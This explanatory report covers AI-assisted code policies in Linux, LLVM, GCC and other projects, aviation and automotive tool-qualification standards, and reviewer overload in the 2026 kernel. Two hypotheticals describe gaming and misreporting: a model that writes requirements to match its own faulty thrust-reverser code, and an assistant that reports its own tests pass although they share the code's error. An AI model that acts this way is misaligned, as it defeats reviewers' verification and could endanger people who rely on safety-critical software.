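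On October 8, 2026, the Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the tag for disclosing AI assistance. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected to removing it without another way to require disclosure. Pinchart thinks a policy is useful even if some people break it, because everyone else learns from it what the project expects. The kernel has always had contributors who cheat and has always rejected their work.

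Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should stop using compilers and write in assembly language, to show that he understood the machine. Torvalds refused to ban particular tools for particular tasks, writing, "I expect people to understand what they are doing." But it can be hard to say when someone understands enough. That same month, Torvalds used an LLM to make sense of a reported bug in code that he found too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. The LLM helped him, but he relied on it for some of the understanding that he expects of submitters.

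Levin posted a patch on October 9 to remove the tag from the documentation. A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* described the patch as a proposal that had not been merged. By late November, Antipov had reported that the community gave up compulsory labeling in October. The decision is clear, and it supersedes the August page. Maintainers still want to know how a submitter made a patch, and attendees at the Summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had 15 months earlier. A separate kernel document on generated content remains in place, and it also calls for disclosure, as Pinchart (2026) pointed out in July.

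LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM wrote the faulty code. That is a real loss, though cover letters stay in the public mailing-list archives, where investigators can find them. LPAR also argues that the GPL will become unenforceable in the United States, because AI output can't be copyrighted there and nobody will know which parts of Linux people wrote. This seems overstated. The official guidance LPAR quotes covers how to claim copyright in a partly AI-generated work. People wrote most of the existing kernel before these tools were available, and an unlabeled patch in 2026 doesn't cancel their copyright.

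### LLVM's "human in the loop"

LLVM is a collection of compiler components that many languages, including Rust and Swift, use to produce machine instructions. LLVM's AI policy lets contributors use any tools, but they must read and review everything an LLM produces before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor is always considered the author, and should be confident that the work is worth a maintainer's time and able to answer questions about it during review.

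Contributors must answer questions about their code, which lets reviewers test whether they have read it. If a patch removes a check from an optimization, a reviewer can ask why the check was unnecessary. A contributor who accepted the patch unread will struggle to answer or will paste the question into a model. LLVM discourages pasting feedback into a model because the contributor learns nothing from it. A good enough model could still supply a convincing answer, so the test is weaker than it would have been a few years ago.

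LLVM asks contributors to label substantial amounts of AI-generated content. The labels are meant to help reviewers, not to record which parts of LLVM a model wrote. The rules apply to design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code. LLVM also strongly recommends that contributors write the description of a change themselves and mention anything they are unsure about.

Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. This rule bans GitHub agents that open or answer proposed changes by themselves, and AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. A human reviewer may still run an AI review tool and share the findings that prove correct. The project's council separately approved one exception, a bot that helps maintain the files for Bazel, a build tool.

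Much of LLVM's policy concerns newcomers. The project labels some easy problems "good first issues" so that new contributors can learn by fixing them, and it forbids anyone to fix these with AI. The problems are rarely urgent, so an automatic fix saves little, and it takes away a chance to learn. An earlier proposal would have limited newcomers' changes to 150 lines, but the policy only advises people to start with something small enough to understand fully. A fixed limit would have been easier to enforce, but 150 lines of routine code can be easier to review than five lines in an optimizer.

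These rules reflect a worry that AI moves work from the author to the reviewer. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and one to review. Someone working full time could create about five hours of reviewing a week. If a model writes each change in ten minutes and the contributor submits it unread, they can create the same five hours of reviewing in under an hour. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" when its burden on maintainers outweighs its benefit to the project. Maintainers can use a standard message to ask the contributor to justify it, label it so that others give it low priority, and have moderators lock the discussion if nothing improves.

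Maintainers used to review weak patches from strangers partly because someone who took the trouble to write one might become a regular contributor. A patch written by a model is weaker evidence of the submitter's interest in the project. But LLVM doesn't treat all AI-assisted work as suspect, and gives the example of a change that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimization preserves a program's meaning. With such a proof, the reviewer depends much less on how carefully the contributor read the code.

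### GCC and the projects with bans

GCC's policy is stricter. Its steering committee approved a working group on AI in April 2026 and announced a policy on July 29. Under GCC's *AI Policy*, the project declines any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from LLM-generated content. lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) defines this as roughly 15 lines or more of code or text, the point at which GNU's guidelines treat copyright as important. Maintainers may accept shorter changes if the contributor marks them with an Assisted-by tag.

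GCC's policy exempts test cases, even long ones, because maintainers can remove a bad test later. Contributors may also use AI for research, debugging, finding bugs and supporting human review, as long as its output doesn't go into the contribution. They may therefore use a model to find a miscompilation and explain its cause, but a person has to write any sizable fix. The policy doesn't define "derived", so it isn't clear how far a programmer must depart from a model's version when rewriting it by hand. Submitters must understand every change, whatever its size, and be prepared to answer questions about it. GCC plans to review the policy by the start of 2027.

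Other projects have gone further and banned AI-generated code. NetBSD, an operating system, has had a ban since 2024, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). It presumes that such code has doubtful copyright status and allows exceptions only with written approval from its core team. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted for a ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, often with KVM, adopted a ban in June 2025 because contributors could not be sure of the legal status of a model's output. By the end of 2025 Zig, a programming language with its own compiler, had banned LLMs from bug reports and comments as well as code.

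One copyright concern is that a model might reproduce somebody else's protected code. Another is that code a model writes from scratch might belong to nobody, which would be a problem for a project that relies on copyright to enforce its license. Linux and LLVM face the same risks but require contributors to ensure that they have the right to submit the code. This gives the projects someone to hold responsible, but contributors usually have no practical way to check a model's output against everything in its training data.

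The usual objection to these bans is that nobody can enforce them. Stoakes (2026) quotes Vlastimil Babka, a kernel developer, describing the same problem with disclosure rules. If a patch shows many signs of machine writing but has no tag, the submitter can deny using an LLM, and the maintainer cannot prove otherwise. Babka thought this had probably happened already in the kernel's memory management subsystem. Bans have the same problem, and they give submitters a stronger incentive to lie, because admitting LLM use means rejection.

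How much undetected AI use matters depends on the purpose of the ban. If the purpose is better code, it is a serious problem. The people who obey may be those who would have checked a model's work most carefully, and the project loses their AI-assisted patches while still receiving patches from people who hide their AI use. If the purpose is to save reviewers' time, a ban helps even when it catches only obvious cases, because a maintainer can close them without arguing about each one. If the concern is copyright, the project can show that it forbade the practice and that the submitter broke the rule, although it would still have to remove the disputed code. Softer rules can also help when compliance can't be proved. LLVM can't prove that someone read a patch, but its reviewers can ask questions and reject the patch if the answers are poor.

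### Whether critical parts have stricter rules

None of the written policies restricts AI most where a mistake would do the most damage. A fault in an optimizer can affect every program it processes, while a fault in a documentation page affects only its readers.

| Project | Machine-written code | Disclosure | Differences between parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Accepted if a person reviews it and signs off | Tag dropped in October 2026; cover letter suggested | None |
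| LLVM | Accepted if the contributor has reviewed it and can answer questions | Label for substantial AI content | Looser for one bot that maintains build files |
| GCC | Declined above roughly 15 lines | Assisted-by tag | Looser for test cases |
| NetBSD | Banned unless the core team approves | Contributor must seek approval | None |

Linux has the same AI rules for memory management as for a driver that hardly anyone uses. In October Torvalds published an experimental set of patches, written with Anthropic's Claude Code under his direction, that changes how the kernel reads from its page cache, the file data it keeps in memory. Nearly every program that reads a file depends on that cache. The written rules require a human review and a human sign-off for these patches, as they do for any AI-assisted driver. Other developers would probably examine the patches far more closely than a driver,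 but that depends on the maintainers' judgement. The kernel's security guide does distinguish between important and obscure code, but only in how people report bugs. Bugs in old, rarely changed drivers need no private report.

GCC comes closest to having two levels, because it accepts long machine-written tests but not long machine-written parts of the compiler. This makes some sense, since a faulty test doesn't change the instructions the compiler produces. But if a test records a wrong result as the expected one, a later correction will look like a regression.

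Within the compiler itself, GCC limits AI-generated changes by length, not risk. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in an optimizer takes well under 15 lines but could miscompile thousands of programs. Maintainers may accept such a change from a model if the contributor marks it as AI-generated and it passes ordinary review, but they would have to decline 200 lines of machine-written documentation.

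## Safety standards for compilers and critical software

Unlike the open-source projects' AI policies, the rules in regulated industries are stricter for software that could do more harm. An aircraft maker must produce far more evidence for flight-control software than for the software in seat-back screens, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The same standards cover the tools that build the software, so they already apply to compilers and, in principle, to AI coding assistants.

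The evidence is expensive, and it costs more at each higher level. LeVasseur (2026), in *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?*, reports interviews with engineers who build cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial machines. The cost gives their teams a strong incentive to confine the most critical logic to the smallest possible part of the system and keep everything else at a lower level, which results in something much like a small trusted computing base. Teams also avoid outside code at the higher levels. An engineering lead in aerospace said, "We must have control of every single line of code."

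### Levels and evidence in DO-178C

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, though not the only one, to satisfy US airworthiness rules. The software's level depends on the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to aircraft makers, lists how many objectives each level has to meet:

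| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None on safety | 0 |

An objective is a statement, such as "source code conforms to standards", that the company must support with evidence. The total numbers of objectives understate the difference between levels A and C, because level A requires stricter testing and more independent checks.

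The target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no company can demonstrate that rate by testing. Butler and Finelli described this problem for life-critical software in general. DO-178C therefore also requires evidence of how people developed and checked the software.

Independence means that someone other than an item's author verifies it, although a tool can sometimes take that person's place. This is the two-key principle from ordinary code review, except that the second person must also record what they checked.

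The standard also requires traceability, which means links between requirements, code and tests. For example, thrust reversers redirect an aircraft's engine thrust forward after landing and could cause a crash if they opened in flight, so the aircraft's designers might require them to stay locked in the air. The software team turns this into a requirement to unlock them only when both main wheels carry weight. A more detailed requirement specifies the two sensors that detect the weight, and a programmer writes code to meet it. The team links each item to the one above it and each test to the requirement it checks. An auditor can then start from any line of code and find out why it exists. Code that leads back to no requirement needs an explanation, so traceability is a good way to find a back door that somebody wrote openly into the source.

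The team writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code they exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "left wheel loaded and right wheel loaded", that takes three tests: both wheels loaded, only the left, and only the right. If the programmer wrote "or" by mistake, the reversers would unlock with only one wheel loaded, and the last two tests would fail. A single test with both wheels loaded would run the faulty line and still pass.

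### When a tool needs qualification

Even when source code is correct, a compiler could turn an "and" into an "or". *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists compilers and code generators among the tools that can introduce errors into airborne software. A company that relies on such a tool's output without fully verifying it must qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that the tool is at least as dependable as the work it replaces.

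A companion standard, DO-330, sets out that evidence. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that its drafters started from DO-178, so it requires plans, requirements and tests for the tool much like those for the aircraft software. The tool's user has duties too, such as defining what they need the tool to do and testing it in the setting where they will run it. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the software and on how the team uses the tool, as tables from the FAA and Rapita Systems show:

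| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the team reduces other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, but the team keeps its other checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

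An AI reviewer that replaced one human check of level A code would need TQL-5. If the team also used the AI review to justify less testing, the tool would need TQL-4. Pothon explains that the second case is stricter because DO-178C relies on several "verification filters" in a row, and this team would be removing one.

Aircraft makers can usually avoid qualifying a compiler by testing the compiled program on the aircraft's own type of hardware. The three wheel tests would catch an "or" in place of an "and" whether the compiler or the programmer introduced it. At level A, the team must also check any instructions the compiler adds that don't correspond directly to the source.

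By the same reasoning, an AI coding assistant needs no qualification if engineers check its code as thoroughly as a colleague's. Otherwise, it needs TQL-1 for level A software, which current models seem unable to meet. Even TQL-4 requires a description of every function the tool has, and nobody can write that for a general-purpose language model. The FAA also expects a company to analyze the effects of any change to a previously qualified tool, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

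### One coding assistant under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, has four safety levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Software with no special safety requirements falls below these levels, in a category called QM. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* and other vendors' guides explain that the standard assesses a tool by whether an error in it could put a dangerous fault into the product or let an existing one through, and by how likely the team is to prevent or detect that error.

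Siemens gives the ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if there is a good argument that the tool cannot cause or miss a dangerous fault, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 for high confidence that the team would prevent or catch the error, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. Together they determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
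| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that a tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. According to Arm, text editors are usually TCL1 and compilers are usually TCL3.

Suppose a team uses an AI assistant to write anti-lock braking code at ASIL D. The code must release a brake when its wheel is about to lock, but in one rare state the assistant's version reads the speed of the wrong wheel. The car could crash as a result, so the assistant is TI2 however the team uses it.

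In the careful version, engineers write the requirements themselves. A colleague who didn't help generate the code reviews every line against the requirements, and another writes tests from them without looking at the code. One test locks each wheel in turn, in every state, and exposes the mistake. The team can then argue for TD1, which gives TCL1, so the assistant needs no qualification.

In the careless version, an engineer accepts the code because the assistant reports that its own tests pass. Those tests confuse the same two wheels as the code does. The team has little reason to expect anyone to notice the error, so the rating is TD3 and the assistant needs qualification at TCL3. Synopsys' *Meeting Auto Safety Standards with EDA Tools & IP Solutions* notes that the car's safety level determines which qualification methods the standard recommends most strongly. At ASIL D, the team would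 be expected to use a tool that has been tested against its own requirements and developed to a safety standard. Both are difficult with a language model, which can answer the same request differently each time. In practice, the team would probably have to go back and verify the code.

The confidence level does not depend on how often a tool makes mistakes or how much it produces. Suppose the assistant gets one function in 100 wrong and the team catches 95% of the errors, so one function in 2,000 is released with an error. At 200 functions a month, the team releases one faulty function every ten months. If the assistant lets the team produce 2,000 functions a month, it releases one every month, even if the reviewers stay as careful with ten times as much to read. The rating would be TD1 in both cases unless somebody reconsidered it.

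Automated checks help reviewers handle the volume of AI-generated code, but they are not always independent of the tool that wrote it. *Generation and Verification* (2026) presents an assistant for car software with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. Developers can run the verification tool on demand, but it applies the same rule checks that the assistant uses internally, so it will miss any fault that those checks missed while the assistant was writing the code.

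### What Ferrocene's qualification contains

Ferrocene is a version of the Rust compiler that Ferrous Systems maintains for safety-critical work. The company calls it the first qualified Rust toolchain. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, has qualified it for use in cars up to ASIL D, and in industrial and medical equipment under comparable standards.

Ferrous Systems' *Introducing the Ferrocene Language Specification* describes the qualification work as "primarily an exercise in documentation". The company needed a precise description of the language to test the compiler against, so it wrote one with AdaCore, a firm with experience of safety certification. A traceability matrix accompanies the specification, similar to the links between requirements and tests in aircraft software. According to slides from the Eclipse Foundation (2023), Ferrocene's developers treat the qualification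 documents and tracing as part of the test suite, which must never break. The evidence also includes a safety manual and signed qualification documents, and subscribers can see a list of known problems.

The qualification covers the compiler but not cargo, the program that most Rust developers use to download libraries and run builds. Ferrous Systems explains in its training material that cargo is excluded because a tool that connects to the internet is hard to qualify. Only part of Rust's core library is certified, and Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.02.0 now available!* puts that part at ASIL B, two levels below the compiler.

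The specification is also weaker evidence than it may sound, because it records what the compiler does. When Ferrous Systems published the first draft, the company said it would correct the specification if it disagreed with the compiler. That makes the compiler's behavior predictable, but a mistake in the compiler could end up in the specification too. CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof that its output matches the source, offers a stronger guarantee.

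Ferrocene's developers prefer to leave the standard Rust compiler unmodified. Rust depends on LLVM, which accepts machine-written code, so such code can end up in a qualified compiler even if Ferrous Systems wrote none of it. Users rely heavily on that compiler. A firmware engineer told LeVasseur that it does roughly 90% of the checking that the engineer's team used to do with external tools.

### What regulators have said about machine-written code

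Aviation regulators have published a good deal about AI that runs on board aircraft but very little about AI that writes ordinary code. The most relevant statement comes from EASA (2026), the European aviation safety agency, in a paper it presented to a conference of aviation authorities in September. EASA writes that AI-based tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that people who rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is about AI tools in general and doesn't mention code generation, but DO-178C already takes essentially the same approach.

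EASA's formal rulemaking has concentrated on kinds of AI other than generative AI. Its November 2025 proposal covers systems that learn from data, and generative AI will come later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends coverage to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "Trustworthy AI tools" among the agency's tasks for 2024 to 2027 but give no details. In the United States, the FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* governs which AI products the agency's own staff may use, not how manufacturers write code.

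More specific standards are in development. ELISA (2026), a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, cites ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for AI planned for the end of 2026.

The US National Academies, which advise the government but don't regulate, have been more direct. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls it "irresponsible and ineffective" to rely on a system whose code nobody has looked at, and the committee behind it expects human review to remain essential. The committee was writing in early 2025, when models were much weaker programmers, and it cites security flaws in code from models that were already old. It also argues that people still have to decide what to build and that a model can't remove the ambiguity from a vague requirement, and this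 argument has aged better.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Supporters of the existing rules can point out that the rules never assumed the programmer was right. DO-178C requires the same checks on code from a veteran engineer as from a new graduate, and a model can be treated as another fallible author. The National Academies committee made no recommendations specific to AI, partly because it expected its general advice to hold. That advice includes preferring automatically verified evidence to documents checked by hand. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) applies this idea by having engineers write the specification while tools verify the model's code against it. The paper acknowledges that certification would also require independence, tool qualification and a check that the requirements are right.

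Critics can reply that the rules cover more than the output. Tests can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so certification also depends on people understanding what they built. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* describes the normal situation as one with "a designer who can readily explain every aspect of system design". That article is about AI on board aircraft, but an engineer who accepts a model's code without reading it can't explain it either.

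For example, suppose a model writes the thrust reverser code first, with "or" in place of "and", and then writes the detailed requirements to match. The requirement is now to unlock the reversers when either wheel carries weight. The code passes its tests, every line traces to a requirement, and the coverage is complete. Only someone who knows why the designers wanted both wheels loaded is likely to object. A human team can make the same mistake by writing its requirements after the code, but a model can produce convincing documents much faster.

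Independence is also harder to judge. DO-178C, published in 2011, defines independence mainly in terms of different people. An AI agent that writes code and another that checks it may look like separate parties, but if both run on the same model, they may well miss the same errors.

The existing rules therefore seem adequate when people write the requirements and someone who didn't rely on the assistant verifies the code. They need revision when a model produces the requirements, code and tests together. In either case, they would be difficult to apply to Linux, because most of the kernel has no written requirements to trace. A maintainer reviewing a patch has to work out what the code should do from the surrounding code, old mailing-list discussions and experience.

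## How review has worked in the Linux kernel in 2026

In 2026 Linux maintainers had to make that kind of judgement far more often. Linux 6.16, released in July 2025 before the surge, had 14,639 changes from 2,057 developers, 310 of them new to the kernel (Corbet, 2025, *Some 6.16 development statistics*). Linux 7.3, released in October 2026, had 28% more changes. It also had 807 new developers, 160% more than 6.16, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*. Maintainers can take less on trust from a stranger, so their review work probably grew faster than the number of changes.

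The number of commits entering Linux during the merge window rose with every release from Linux 7.0, which had 12,468, to Linux 7.4, which had 19,671, according to Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History*. Torvalds thought AI was the main reason. In *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*, Larabel (2026) quotes him saying that developers may also have wanted their work in 7.4 because they expected it to receive long-term support.

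### Bug reports and late fixes

Much of the extra work began with bug reports. PC Gamer's *Major Linux kernel dev says we 'can't ignore' AI* summarizes a March interview in which Greg Kroah-Hartman said that AI-generated reports had changed within about a month from "slop" to real bugs, though he didn't know why. He had also given a model one crude prompt, and it returned 60 problems with a fix for each. About a third of the fixes were wrong, although even those pointed to a relatively real problem. Somebody had to read all 60 fixes to find the wrong ones.

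Even good reports can waste time when many people send the same one. The kernel's security list is private, so people reporting a bug can't see that someone else already has. In May Torvalds complained that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" (GamingOnLinux, 2026). Kundu's *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* explains that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Some of the bugs already had fixes, according to HotHardware's *Torvalds Tightens Linux Kernel Rules To Reject Deluge Of Low-Value AI Fixes*. A developer has to read each duplicate far enough to recognize the bug, even though it may add little to the first report.

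A week later Torvalds complained about the fifth release candidate of Linux 7.1, which was much larger than usual for that stage, mostly because of trivial fixes to old problems. He said he would have to be more "hard-nosed" about such changes late in the cycle. According to Neowin, he wanted developers to check whether each request fixed a regression or could wait for the next release. AI tools were only part of the cause, since developers had chosen to use them on things that didn't matter much.

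Torvalds argued that a trivial fix has a low chance of causing trouble, but "low chance is still not zero chance". The risk adds up when there are many fixes. The seventh release candidate of Linux 7.2, in August, contained more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors, by a count that TechRadar cites. If each fix had a 1% chance of introducing a new bug, independently of the others, the release candidate would contain about four new bugs on average. The chance that it contained none would be 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2%.

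The late release candidates were still large despite the stricter line. Torvalds said the sixth had more commits than any other sixth candidate in years, and he described the late candidates' size as the "new normal".

### A queue with three reviewers

One person using an AI model can produce dozens of patches in an afternoon. The few people who know that part of the kernel then have to review each patch, and training another reviewer takes years.

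Suppose three people each spend 20 hours a week reviewing patches for one subsystem. A patch takes an hour on average, so together they can review 60 a week. The simplest queueing model treats the three reviewers as one pool and assumes that patches arrive at random and vary in how long they take to review. In this model, the average time in weeks from a patch's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals).

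The wait is a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours, with 50 patches a week, and half a week with 58. Sixteen percent more patches make the wait five times as long, even though the reviewers can still keep up.

The three reviewers can't keep up with 75 patches a week. The backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 150 by the end of a ten-week release cycle. If one reviewer left at the start of the cycle, it would reach 350. If instead a fourth joined at the end, the team could handle 80 a week and would need 30 weeks to clear the backlog of 150.

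The reviewers could also avoid a backlog by spending 48 minutes on each patch instead of an hour. Nobody outside the subsystem would be able to tell that they were reading less carefully, which is more worrying for a trusted component than a visible delay.

The networking subsystem has had this kind of overload. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," wrote Jakub Kicinski, one of its maintainers. He reported merging 632 patches into the stream of fixes and 648 into the stream for the next release. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* quotes his estimate that a third to a half of the 648, or 216 to 324 patches, "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". These patches were good enough to merge, but they took attention from more important work.

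Networking maintainers have tried several ways to relieve the pressure. Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel* reports that in October they held back more than 50 fixes for Linux 7.4 and asked the people who send them collections of patches to trim those collections too. This kept the fixes out of the last weeks before a release, but somebody still had to review them.

Andrew Lunn, another networking developer, proposed deleting drivers for old network cards, most of them from the last century. Newcomers with AI tools and fuzzers kept finding bugs in these drivers, and fixing them made little sense if nobody used the hardware. Phoronix's *Linux May Drop Old Network Drivers* puts the proposed deletion at 27,600 lines. Lunn split the deletion into one patch per driver so that anyone who still had a card could bring its driver back and maintain it. Deletion is probably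 the best of the remedies when a driver has no users, because it ends the bug reports and leaves less code to trust.

The maintainers also added reviewing capacity. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes how they run several of the most advanced models on each patch to filter out false findings, though Kicinski cautioned that "the LLMs can only do so much". NewsBreak's *Amid All The AI Generated Patches & Bug Reports* reports that the networking subsystem gained one more human maintainer in late November.

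### Fewer reviewers for memory management

Memory management has been losing experienced people. This part of the kernel decides which memory each program may use, so a fault in it can break the separation between programs. Andrew Morton, who had maintained it since before developers regarded it as a separate subsystem, announced on April 21 that he would begin to step away. LWN's *A new era for memory-management maintainership* (2026) reports that developers at a conference soon afterwards discussed how to manage without him and left many questions open. The article does not connect his decision with AI.

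Lorenzo Stoakes, an Arm engineer who has worked on Linux since 2014 and written a book about its memory manager, gave up several reviewing roles in November. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* lists them as the core code, Rust, huge pages (which handle memory in larger blocks), reclaim (which frees memory when the system runs short) and a miscellaneous category. He stayed on in the areas where he is a maintainer.

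In his announcement, Stoakes wrote that careless AI work had grown steadily from an occasional nuisance to "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". This is his impression of his own inbox, and other parts of the kernel may receive less. Antipov writes that models created up to 25% of the requests to change the kernel by late 2026, but gives no source for the figure.

Stoakes divided the patches he used to receive among four other people, according to Antipov. His queue got shorter, but the subsystem still had the same number of patches and less of his time. About a month earlier, he had said that what kills a project is "1,000 slop submissions that 2 or 3 people have to do something with".

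At the October Maintainers Summit, Torvalds blamed the submitters more than the tools, saying that the real problem was patches from people who knew neither the kernel nor how to use an LLM well. Linux Stans reports that he advised maintainers to give such patches low priority and said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Following that advice would help people like Stoakes, who could leave a poor patch unread for longer, but it would also delay good work from newcomers, because a maintainer often can't tell a careful patch from a careless one without reading it.

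### The BPF report

BPF lets users load small programs into a running kernel. A component called the verifier checks each program first, and if it wrongly accepts one, that program may be able to read or change the kernel's own memory. On November 8 Torvalds passed on a report from Alexei Starovoitov, a BPF maintainer, that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Linuxiac quotes Torvalds as saying that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", but he thought most other areas of the kernel had not reached that point.

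The announcement gave no numbers, so nobody outside BPF can tell how large the difference is or how long it has lasted. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* suggests two reasons why BPF might be ahead. Many of Starovoitov's patches come with a test, which stops the same bug from returning unnoticed. Chris Mason, a developer at Meta, had also been running AI reviews of BPF patches for some time and may have caught bugs before they entered the kernel.

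The second reason is doubtful, because Mason's tools reviewed networking patches too, and networking was still overwhelmed. BPF is also much smaller and has no drivers for forgotten hardware, so it may have had fewer old bugs to find.

If that is right, other areas could follow once people have found most of the old bugs in them. Kroah-Hartman told the Summit to expect a "firehose" of reports and patches for roughly 18 months, after which most of the bugs should be fixed. This is plausible for bugs in existing code, though new code will bring new ones. It is less convincing for the submissions that Stoakes complained about, since people can send careless patches whether or not the kernel has bugs left.

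### Whether AI-assisted patches cause more regressions

Fixing bugs quickly helps only if the fixes are right. The events of 2026 are good evidence that reviewers have too much to do, but they don't show whether more faults are getting past them. To find out, someone would have to know which patches involved AI and compare how often those patches and the others later caused regressions.

The Assisted-by tag was the only systematic record of AI use. LWN counted 31 commits with the tag in Linux 7.0 and 1,884 in Linux 7.3, about 60 times as many. AI use almost certainly grew, but the instructions for the tag first shipped with 7.0, so some of the increase must come from people learning that it existed. Both counts are also too low, partly because some contributors ignored the rule. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* points out that the guidelines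 also exempted trivial uses, and that a maintainer who cleaned up a generated patch by hand didn't have to mention it. The tag is now gone, so later releases will have no comparable count.

Nobody appears to have published a regression rate for 2026, either for AI-assisted patches or for all patches. A researcher could estimate one from bug fixes, using the labels that identify which change introduced each bug, but up to a fifth of those labels may be wrong. The estimate would also come late, because bugs can go unnoticed for a long time. Torvalds used an LLM in October to find bugs that had been in the kernel for 13 years.

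Even if every AI-assisted patch were labelled correctly, comparing their regression rate with that of other patches would not show whether models write worse code. A higher rate could also arise because newcomers use models more, or because people use them to repair obscure code where any change is risky. Comparing 2026 with 2025 has a similar problem, because 2026 had more developers, more newcomers and far more people searching for bugs, which raises the number found even if the code is no worse.

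### The ext4 pull request

Without a regression rate, Torvalds has had to decide on general grounds how much risk to accept, and he explained his reasoning in late November. On November 24, Ted Ts'o, the longtime maintainer of the ext4 filesystem, sent him a pull request (a collection of patches to merge) when Linux 7.4 was at its fourth release candidate, a stage when only fixes should go in. Ext4 is one of the most widely used Linux filesystems, which organize files on a disk, and a fault in it can destroy data.

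The request inserted 41,197 lines and deleted 621, across 94 commits by 35 authors (Linux Stans, 2026). Most of the lines were new tests for KUnit, the kernel's framework for testing individual pieces of its code. Only about 3,500 of the changed lines were outside the 22 test files. Ts'o wrote that the tests made it safer to validate AI-generated patches.

Those 3,500 lines included many bug fixes, most of which Ts'o described as AI-generated. One prevented data loss when ext4 converts certain files to a newer format. Others stopped the kernel from using memory after freeing it, or from reading and writing out of bounds when a disk's contents were damaged. Another made ext4 record failed writes so that it could report them to programs that check whether their data is safe. Three more changes only made the filesystem faster.

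Torvalds replied four hours later. He thought the tests belonged on a separate branch until the next merge window, and he disagreed that anything called a fix may go into a release candidate. He wrote that both people and AI still add bugs when they fix things. He argued that a bug hidden for years must be subtle, so its fix touches subtle code that rarely runs and may well be wrong too. He added that this many new lines could cause problems even if normal builds skip most of them. He told Ts'o to "tell your AI companion to get its act together" and said he would ignore the next request like it.

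Ts'o apologized. He had kept the tests on a separate branch and put them at the end of the request so that he could easily drop them if Torvalds objected. He offered to send a shorter version and hold the tests back until the merge window.

But by then Torvalds had already done the merge on his own machine, resolving by hand the conflicts between changes to the test infrastructure and other work. He still objected but didn't think the merge was worth undoing, so he published it less than three hours after Ts'o's reply and asked Ts'o to check it. Root.cz's *Ted Ts'o to od Linuse schytal* highlights his admission that the result looked obviously correct but he had not run any of the tests.

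### Tests in place of reading

Torvalds could not have read the whole ext4 pull request before accepting it. He published the merge within 11 hours of receiving the request, and reading its 41,197 lines would take more than 100 hours at 400 lines an hour, which is quick for kernel code. He relied on Ts'o, which is how the kernel's process is meant to work. Ts'o in turn wanted to rely partly on tests to check AI-generated fixes.

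This is a sensible use of tests, because a good test, once written, can check every later patch to the same code in seconds. In the queue example, it would shorten the hour each patch takes.

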